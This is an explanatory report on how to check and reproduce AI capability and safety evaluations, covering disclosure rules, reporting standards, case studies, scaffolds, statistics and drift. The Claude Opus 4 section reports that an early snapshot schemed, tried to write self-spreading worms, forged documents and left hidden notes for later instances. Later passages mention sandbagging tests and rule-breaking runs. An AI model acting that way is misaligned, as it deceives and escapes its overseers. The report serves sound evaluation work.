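| Controlled | Release would be risky, but experts can review the material in confidence | Private access for reviewers; in public, a summary, reasons for each redaction and the reviewers' scope statement | Strong but qualified |
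| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim, and the reasons why neither other level is possible | Context only |

At the restricted level, authors must narrow their claim, a step Vishwarupe and colleagues call "right-scaling". They may still report the result as background or operational experience, but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or that its safeguards suffice. A paper whose main result is restricted would not qualify as an empirical safety paper.

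This seems right for reassuring claims, because readers have only the company's word if nobody outside it can examine the evidence. But the rule also covers claims that a model has crossed a threshold, where it could do harm. If an evaluator found a dangerous ability in a checkpoint that the developer will not show to anyone else, the evaluator could publish the warning only as context. A mistaken warning usually does less harm than a mistaken reassurance, so a warning based on restricted evidence probably deserves more weight than the proposal gives it.

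### The confidential panel

Controlled claims would go to a panel of five to seven people serving three-year terms. The panel would check that the material was too sensitive to publish, and could send a claim back to the public level. Members would work on secure systems at a host organisation, such as a national AI safety institute, with logged access and no local copies. They would see the material without the authors' names, but with a hash from the host establishing where it came from. They would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words recording caveats and recommended limits on the claim. For material without hazardous content, a single expert could sign instead of the panel.

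The conference would choose the host so that authors could not pick a lenient one. Vishwarupe and colleagues would start with a checklist in the first year, pilot the panel on at most five papers in the second, and add visible labels and sanctions in the third. The sanctions range from a request for revision to rejection without review.

The budget is 40 to 60 hours per paper across the whole panel, or roughly six to twelve hours per member. That is enough to read the scoring rules and a sample of prompts, but hardly enough to rerun a large evaluation. In an invented example, a developer claims that a model stays below a biological and chemical danger threshold on 2,400 prompts. The panel finds the claim adequately supported within its scope, but notes that the marking model's scores differed from those of human markers about 8% of the time, that the testers used no scaffold, and that nobody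 checked whether the tested model recognised the test. These caveats are useful because a reader could not learn them from the claim alone.

Another claim in the same example is that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%. "Reduces" is presumably a mistake for "increases", which is easy to spot in an inventory because the verb is next to the numbers.

The rules on conflicts of interest need more work. In the main text, members must step aside if they have collaborated with the authors' organisation in the past five years. That could exclude many people at AISI and METR, who know these models best because they have tested them with the developers' help. An appendix requires members to step aside only for co-authorship, funding, shareholdings and family ties. An AISI employee could then review a claim about a model that AISI had tested, and might be reluctant to contradict colleagues.

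### Objections to the proposal

One of the five objections that Vishwarupe and colleagues answer is that hazardous tests cannot be public. They reply that only the first level requires publication. Medical ethics boards, classified peer review and software vulnerability teams already let small trusted groups examine material that cannot be published. This is a good answer for test prompts, but a weaker one for a live test of whether a model helps someone build a weapon, which Vishwarupe and colleagues place at the restricted level.

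Another objection is that reproducibility assumes a fixed setting, while real use keeps changing. They accept this but reply that a scope statement at least makes the mismatch visible. They also accept that developers might capture the panel or that members might leak material, and they propose recusal, fixed terms and access logs as safeguards.

The remaining objections concern whether developers would take part. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect that they would, because peer review gives a claim a standing that a company's own document lacks. They add that if a company cannot meet even the controlled level, readers have learned something about the claim. But developers already make their most important safety claims in system cards and risk reports, and METR publishes its findings on its own site. The rule would not apply to any of these, because they don't go through a conference. A company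 that disliked the rule could keep its evidence in a system card, where governments and customers already look for it.

The inventory doesn't depend on NeurIPS. Anyone can write one for a system card and use the blank cells as a list of questions for the developer.

### STREAM and Evaluation Cards

Two other schemes help fill in the cells. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and nonprofits, and set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. The criteria cover how the testers wrote and marked the questions, how they elicited answers, how humans did on the same test, and what score would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability. A report earns full, half or no credit on each criterion.

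STREAM requires a report to state which version of the model the evaluators tested, whether it matches the released version, and which safeguards were active. If the evaluators tested only an earlier or different version, full credit also requires an estimate of the difference in ability. Developers may withhold sensitive details without losing credit if they give those details to an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

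McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the STREAM standard while describing a badly flawed evaluation, as long as it includes enough detail for readers to see the flaws, so even a perfect score does not show that a test is good. They score only the reporting, and only what appears in the report itself, so a fact that readers could find in a separate paper does not count.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed of their time. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully explained how the testers elicited answers, or specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

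Missing details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology, in a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The 59% scores were accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded from them that o3 was no better at virology than o1, which was probably wrong.

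Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, work at a much larger scale. They collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, and their software flags four things about them:

- whether the report gives the basic settings for a rerun
- how complete the documentation is
- who reported the result
- whether scores from different sources are comparable

They deliberately assign no grades or pass marks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacks at least one basic setting, such as the maximum length of an answer. When a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers gave none.

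For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported scores for the same pair, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. That threshold ignores random variation between runs, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

Evaluation Cards quickly show whether anyone else has measured the same thing, but they do not reliably identify the exact version of a model. The software matches variant names such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" to one entry so that it can collect results from different sources. A checker who suspects that two versions differ has to check the original reports. Private tests of dangerous abilities may have no public record to collect.

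### OpenAI's o3: a preview that customers never got

In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3, which it had not yet released. It reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems on which models such as GPT-4 scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, measured its score at about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

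OpenAI had given some warning when its research head, Mark Chen, attributed the high score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computation on each problem. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, but many people remembered only the 25% score.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's figure and Epoch's: OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power, or a different set of problems. OpenAI's figure may come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. That difference probably can't explain the whole gap. The released model solved 10% of Epoch's set, or 29 problems. If the larger set contains the smaller one, the model solved at most 29 of the 180, or 16%.

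ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a reasoning benchmark made of visual puzzles, documented the change in the model much better. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview solved 75.7% of 100 semi-private tasks with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts at each and about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI chose both levels of computation and had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set.

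After the release, OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the preview. It could handle images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and products, and it did not have the preview's level of computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives 41% for the released model at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, so ARC Prize published no official score, and it is not known how close the released model could have come to the preview.

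ARC Prize published its testing software, the released model's answers to the public tasks, and the attempts and prompt from its high-compute test of the preview. Anyone can regrade those answers, but only OpenAI could run the preview again.

The FrontierMath claim is much harder to check. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems, and Epoch may publish scores but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so a new score would not be comparable with either old one. Epoch has published its evaluation code and twelve of the problems.

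### Meta's Llama 4 Maverick: a version tuned for the test

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and let anyone download its parameters. The announcement reported a high score on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score was for an "experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta had disclosed the difference, but readers had to notice that phrase and understand what it meant.

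LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said Meta should have made this clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what voters had preferred, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked far lower. Forlini reports that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, and that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

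The released version is unusually easy to check, because anyone can download the parameters and Meta cannot alter the copies people already have. Outsiders could not run the experimental version themselves, but the published comparisons are good evidence about its style. Those comparisons could not show how much Meta's tuning had changed its other abilities.

### Claude Opus 4: a warning about an early snapshot

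Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. It found that the snapshot schemed and deceived more than any frontier model it had encountered. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), the snapshot tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later instances of itself. Anthropic published the advice in its system card in May 2025, when it released the final model.

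Apollo tested one snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and made a judgment about that snapshot. Anthropic made a different judgment, that the later, released model was safe enough. People sometimes merge these claims and say that an outside evaluator told Anthropic not to release Claude Opus 4, and an inventory keeps them separate. The snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text that sets up a model's task, and Anthropic had not yet fixed this when Apollo ran its tests. Anthropic thought this largely, though not entirely, explained Apollo's results, which broadly matched its own observations.

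Outsiders could confirm what Apollo advised, because Anthropic published it, but they could not measure how often the snapshot schemed, since no customer had access to it. They could test the released model in similar scenarios, and a good result would support Anthropic's judgment. It would not show whether Anthropic's explanation was right, because that would require running the same test on both versions. Apollo apparently did not repeat its assessment on the final model.

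These cases also show that a checker can't assume which version will perform worse. McCaslin and colleagues note that early snapshots are often less capable than the final model, but o3's preview outscored the released version. For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the most worrying case is a release that is more capable than the version tested.

### An inventory for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its announcement gave a hallucination rate (how often the model presents false information as fact) of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures come from an internal benchmark that OpenAI also covers in the system card. Forlini found from archived copies of the page that OpenAI changed them to 2% and 9.4% within a few hours, then changed them back by the next evening.

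The table treats this passage as separate claims, along with two other scores from the same announcement.

| Claim | Kind | What the scope statement must include | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra hallucinated 4.2% of the time | Measurement | OpenAI's internal benchmark; highest score at any effort setting | Number of test items; why the figure was briefly 2% |
| Sol hallucinated 12.2% of the time | Measurement | The same benchmark | Why the figure was briefly 9.4% |
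| Astra hallucinates about a third as often as Sol | Inference from both scores | Same settings for both models | With the temporary figures, about a fifth |
| Astra scored 99.99% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 | Measurement | A particularly powerful scaffold; 63% with the standard one | Which figure is closer to ordinary use |
| Sol scored 5.5% on OpenAI's version of the hacking test ExploitBench | Measurement | Which reasoning level OpenAI used | OpenAI also published 11.5%, from a level that customers cannot buy |
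| The scores are OpenAI's "best estimate of available model performance" | Judgment | Which available model, at which setting | How far the highest score at any setting reflects ordinary use |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, scaffold and run. That is plausible, and an outside benchmark specialist told her that late changes are normal. But a variation of a few points would be as large as Astra's whole hallucination rate. To judge whether the difference between 2% and 4.2% matters, a reader would need to know how many questions OpenAI asked. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card did not give this number.

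The mathematics scores in the same announcement are easier to interpret because Epoch publishes the size of its test. The hardest tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems, of which 41 are private. Astra's 97.6% is therefore 40 out of 41. OpenAI gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%, which matches 36, 32 and 34 problems. The drop of almost ten points was only four problems, and a reader can work this out without access to the model or the questions.

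For the hallucination claim, the evidence supports something like this: "OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, at its best setting, hallucinated 4.2% of the time on an internal test of unstated size. OpenAI published this figure on 3 September 2026, replaced it with 2% the same day, and restored it by the next evening." A second team can work out from this what to ask OpenAI for before trying to reproduce the result.

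## Rerunning the test

Once a checker knows exactly what an evaluator claimed, they can try to rerun the test, though rarely in full. The table lists four options, from the strongest check on the original result to the weakest. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download.

| What the checker runs | Who could do it | If the results agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tests on the same checkpoint | The original evaluator, or a team that the evaluator and developer both equip | The measurement is sound, though any flaw in the tests remains | One run had a mistake or an unreported setting, or the gap is due to chance |
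| The same tests on the released version | Whoever holds the tests, once the model is on sale | The finding also holds for what customers use | The versions or their safeguards may differ, so the original result may still be right |
| Public tests of the same ability | Anyone who can use the model | The ability is probably real, unless the model saw the answers in training | The tests may measure different things, or one may be faulty |
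| The same tests on a comparable open-weight model | Whoever holds the tests | Models at about this level do get such scores | Very little, because the models differ |

Rerunning a test on the original checkpoint is the only direct way to check the published number. It is a weaker check on the conclusion, because a flawed test gives the same wrong result twice. For example, repeating OpenAI's virology test would again have missed the gap between o3 and o1 that SecureBio found with a better format. For claims about what a model can do, agreement between two different tests is often better evidence than agreement between two runs of the same test.

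The released version is usually the closest that a team outside the original agreement can get to the version that was tested. Its score can differ a great deal from the tested version's, as it did with o3, so a mismatch doesn't show that the evaluator made a mistake.

Anyone can run public tests, but the results can be misleading. Of the 228 software tasks in METR's suite, 34 are public. In a March note, METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons using only the private tasks. For most models, the 50% time horizon moved by no more than 5 to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that a handful of tasks had a large effect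 on the estimate. Even so, an outsider with only the public tasks would have rated Opus 4.6 much higher than someone with the private ones.

An evaluator who has lost access to the original model can still run the private tests on an open-weight one. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of overall ability. The lag in hacking ability seems longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months in October, and AISI measured 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short hacking tasks, but only like Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on long simulated attacks.

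A checker can therefore find a reasonable open-weight substitute for a closed model that is about half a year old, but not for one just released. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. An open-weight model's failure on a test is almost no evidence about what a stronger closed model can do. If the open-weight model passes, a developer's claim that its newer model can't do the same task looks doubtful, and poor elicitation is the first thing to suspect.

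### Differences in the model and the set-up

Two careful teams can get different results because they tested different versions of a model under the same name. Claude Mythos Preview had an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger April version, which Anthropic gave to participants in its limited-access programme, Project Glasswing. Epoch AI attributes part of the dispute over the model's hacking ability to the difference between these versions. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which was roughly true of the early checkpoint.

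Safeguards can lower a model's score without changing its ability. Suppose a version without safeguards solved 60 of an evaluator's 100 tasks. A second team gives the same tasks to the released version, which refuses 40 of them and solves 36 of the other 60. The score drops from 60% to 36%, even though the released version solved 60% of the tasks it attempted. The second team should report refusals separately, but it still could not conclude that the two versions are equally able, because the released version probably refused the most dangerous tasks, and those may also be the hardest.

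The scaffold and the budget matter just as much. Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI caps its short hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens per attempt to compare models over time, though it accepts that the cap understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. A second team that ran the same model on the same tasks with a larger budget would have reported a higher score, even if both teams were honest.

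The effect is larger in long attacks on simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved AISI's results there by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 does better on long hacking tasks when the scaffold condenses earlier work and keeps the important parts available, so a team with a simpler scaffold would conclude that the model was weaker.

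### How scoring changed the GPT-5.6 Sol result

Even two teams with identical transcripts can publish very different numbers. METR's time horizon comes from a curve that it fits to a model's successes and failures. The chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time *t* is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

*h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that best match the runs, so its estimate depends on which runs it counts as successes.

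METR's three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours) differed only in how METR counted the rule-breaking runs. A second team could repeat the rest of METR's work exactly, leave those runs out, and publish 71 hours instead of the 11.3 that METR's standard rule gave.

The gap is so wide partly because METR has few long tasks, and none longer than 30 hours. Excluding the rule-breaking runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the 71-hour figure is so uncertain. If the model appears to pass nearly every long task, the data don't show where the curve should fall. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite.

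The scoring rule also helps only if someone identifies the runs it applies to. METR flags suspicious runs by hand and with software, and several people review them before METR changes a score. According to OpenAI's playbook, this review cut METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6. A team that used METR's rule but skipped its review would probably have reported a figure about twice as high.

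### Two values for Claude Opus 4.5

An evaluator's estimate can change even when the model has not. METR first estimated a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, using 170 tasks. In January 2026, it raised the estimate to 320 minutes, using 228 tasks (METR, 2026). It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

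METR had also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. It ran the old tasks in Inspect to see how much this mattered and got an estimate of 270 minutes. Either the move or chance seems to have lowered the estimate slightly, while the new tasks raised it. All three figures fall well within the original 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes.

In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty term had made every curve slightly too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing it cut recent models' figures by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20%, its horizon would fall from 320 minutes to 256, less than METR's first estimate. Someone who reran the January tests with the corrected analysis and got 260 minutes would not have found a discrepancy.

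METR has since changed its tasks again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's new evaluations of public models in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon therefore means little unless you know the version of the task suite and the date of the analysis.

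METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can check the analysis without running any model. The March note shows why this is worthwhile. METR reanalyzed Opus 4.6's results as if it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the record strictly better, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length.

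In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. He found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices, often a factor of two in either direction. One of the original METR paper's main authors has written that many people overstate the precision of the estimates (METR (2026)). If a second team wrote its own tasks and got a horizon of three hours where METR had five, the two results would be compatible.

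### Why the same input gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same input always produces the same output.

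In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A developer's servers process requests from many customers together, and the size of each batch can change the order in which the chips do the sums. The model's probabilities therefore differ slightly from one request to the next.

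These differences usually have no effect. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is ranked higher, and the model then continues from a different text. If a rerun has a 99.9% chance of choosing the same token at each step, its chance of reproducing a 1,000-token answer exactly is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For a run of 100,000 tokens, the chance is practically zero.

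Some services let customers fix the random seed, which makes the random draws repeatable but doesn't remove the rounding differences. A developer could remove most of those by processing requests in a fixed way, though this would be somewhat slower, and customers normally can't control it. Results vary further in tasks that use tools, because a program may respond a moment later than it did last time and lead the model to try something else.

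How much chance affects a score depends on the tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If there were 30 such tasks and the model had an even chance on each of the ten uncertain ones, the score from one run of each task would average 15. Chance alone would usually put the score between 12 and 18, or 40% to 60%. METR runs each task six times to reduce this noise.

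### How many runs it takes to see a difference

AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview show how little a small number of runs can settle. AISI built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a first checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later checkpoint in 6 of 10. The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to settle whether it did.

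Chance could easily have produced this gap. Together the two checkpoints finished nine of 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, any nine of the 20 attempts were equally likely to be the successful ones. Of the 167,960 ways to choose nine attempts out of 20, 62,120 split the successes between the checkpoints by 3 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction. Two equally capable checkpoints would therefore differ by at least this much 37% of the time.

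Statisticians call this calculation Fisher's exact test and its result a p-value. Researchers commonly call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. The later checkpoint would have needed to finish 9 of its 10 attempts to meet that standard.

A similar calculation shows how many attempts would be enough. Suppose the true success rates are 30% and 60%, and a checker wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of attempts for each checkpoint is approximately

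n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The checker needs about 40 attempts with each checkpoint, or about 49 with Fisher's test, which is more conservative. With ten attempts each, Fisher's test would detect a true difference of this size only about 12% of the time. Smaller differences need far more data. For example, telling 30% from 40% takes about 350 attempts with each checkpoint.

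Few outsiders could afford to rerun the test. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 80 attempts could use as many as 8 billion tokens. A short pre-release window makes a rerun even harder.

The later checkpoint was probably better, because it did better on both of AISI's simulated networks. It finished the second, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier checkpoint never did. That result is also weak alone, with a p-value of 0.21 if the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts. AISI also counts how many of the 32 steps each attempt completed in "The Last Ones", where the first checkpoint averaged 22. A step count uses more of the information in each run than pass or fail, so comparing step counts should need fewer attempts.

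The same uncertainty applies to AISI's original figure. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. A second team that got one success, or six, in ten runs of the same checkpoint would not have contradicted AISI's result.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

A checker can detect smaller differences by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Some tasks are much harder than others, and this variation can hide a real difference between versions, but it mostly cancels out when both attempt the same tasks.

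When METR moved to Inspect, o3's time horizon on the old tasks was 78 minutes, compared with 94 in Vivaria. The 95% intervals, 39 to 150 minutes and 49 to 171, overlap almost entirely, so the difference isn't clear from them alone. But when METR compared the scores task by task, it found that o3 and GPT-4o had done significantly better in Vivaria, while the other three models it compared had not. METR concluded that o3 and GPT-4o were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold.

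An invented example shows the arithmetic. Two versions of a model attempt the same 40 tasks once each. The old version passes 16 and the new one passes 24, with these results:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 15 | 1 |
| Old version fails | 9 | 15 |

Comparing the two versions task by task gives a p-value of about 0.02, while comparing only their totals from the same runs, 16 of 40 and 24 of 40, gives about 0.12 with Fisher's test. The versions agreed on 30 tasks, which provide no evidence about which version is better. Of the other ten, the new version passed nine and the old version passed one. If the versions were equally good, each of these ten tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1, in either direction, would happen 22 times in 1,024, or about 2% of the time.

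Matching by task works only with enough different tasks. AISI has two simulated networks, so matching would hardly help there, and the only remedy is more attempts. The checker must also run both versions, so the old one must still be available.

### What OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report

A second team can avoid many of these problems if the first report describes its set-up fully. OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, describes what the company thinks such a report should contain. Under its guidance, evaluators first state which kind of claim they are making, because each kind needs a different set-up.

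| Claim | Set-up OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| A model can do something | The strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared scaffold or a standard set chosen in advance |
| Safeguards resist attack | The strongest credible attack from the relevant kind of attacker, within a stated budget |

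AISI's 2.5-million-token cap is sensible for comparing models but poor for estimating the most a model can do. Distinguishing these two purposes would prevent some needless disputes. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants evaluators to call the score a lower bound.

The playbook also lists what a report should describe, subject to security and confidentiality:

- the claim, and what the tasks test
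- the model, its reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards
- the budget in tokens, time, attempts and money
- how the evaluators drew out the model's best performance
- how they looked for problems that could distort the score, and what they did about any they found

OpenAI wants evaluators to check for shortcuts and tasks the model has already seen, which raise a score, and for refusals, which lower it. Faulty tasks can also distort a score. Evaluators should also check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by suggesting that the model might lose abilities or not be released if it scored highly. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test. A second team therefore needs to know whether the original evaluators read the reasoning or only counted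 correct answers.

OpenAI's list of advice is useful but omits confidence intervals, so a report could follow it and still present scores of 3 out of 10 and 6 out of 10 as a doubling. OpenAI also suggests its own Codex software as a possible shared scaffold for comparing coding agents. Codex is open source, so another team can easily use the same version, but it may suit OpenAI's models better than a rival's. A checker who repeats such a comparison should use at least one scaffold that neither developer built.

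## When the model has changed or been withdrawn

A second team can rerun even a well-documented test only while the model is still available and behaves as it did when first tested. Withdrawal is easy to notice because requests fail, but drift, a change in how a model behaves under the same name, is much easier to miss because requests still return answers.

Retraining is only one cause of drift. A developer may point a general name at a newer version. When *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) described this problem, OpenAI's GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the default could change with each release. Someone may also alter the system prompt, as happened three times in 2025 to the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X. Server faults can also cause drift. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure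 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them, and at the worst point affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A team that reran a benchmark during those weeks could have got a lower score and wrongly blamed the original evaluators.

### The ChatGPT study of 2023 and a longer record

Public argument about drift began in July 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many readers took the results as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse. Michaelov and colleagues report that performance on one test, which involved saying whether a number was prime, varied by up to 60% between versions.

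Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, pointed out that the test initially contained only prime numbers. A model that always answered "prime" would therefore get full marks, and one that always answered "not prime" would get none, though neither could tell the difference. When they added non-prime numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The model's usual answer had changed, but there was little sign that it had become worse at identifying primes.

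Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) raise a further objection in passing in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*: OpenAI had labelled the March and June models as different versions, so the study comparing them did not catch a silent change under a fixed name. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so outsiders can no longer rerun that half of the comparison.

Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, tracked four GPT models over a longer period, the 18 months ending in December 2025. They repeatedly gave the models the same prompts, asking them to predict the bandgaps of the same compounds. A bandgap is roughly the energy an electron needs before the material can conduct electricity. The table shows each model's average error, in electronvolts (eV), and the largest departure from that average at any check.

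| Model | Average error | Largest departure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% |
| A GPT model fine-tuned on the task | 0.84 eV | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% |

GPT-4o's 43% jump is about 0.8 eV. Venugopal and colleagues trace it to a change at OpenAI on 20 November 2024. One of GPT-4o's dated versions has that date, so the jump may come from a switch to a new version rather than drift within one.

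The smaller figures are harder to interpret, and GPT-4's 9% could easily be due to chance. Venugopal and colleagues took the most common of ten answers for each compound, which removes some of the chance variation between runs, but they did not separate the remaining variation from drift. The largest departure also tends to grow with the number of checks.

### Comparing samples of answers

Rerunning a benchmark every day would detect large changes, but it is expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day for about $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days. Researchers have since found cheaper ways to detect a change without measuring what the model can do.

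Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two samples of text, one from a trusted reference and one from the service under test. Their method needs only the model's answers, so it works with any ordinary interface:

1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts, and collect about ten answers to each from the reference and ten from the service, with the same settings.
2. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
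3. Average that count for pairs within the reference sample, for pairs within the service's sample, and for mixed pairs with one answer from each.
4. Add the two within-sample averages and subtract twice the mixed average. The result is a distance between the samples.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the models differ.

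Suppose two answers from the same sample agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, while two answers from different samples agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both samples came from the same model, answers from different samples would agree about as often as answers from the same sample, and the distance would be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues tried this test on models they had altered themselves. The alterations included quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer digits to save money, and watermarking, which biases word choice so that software can later recognise the text. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much weaker against the mildest quantization. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even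 when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

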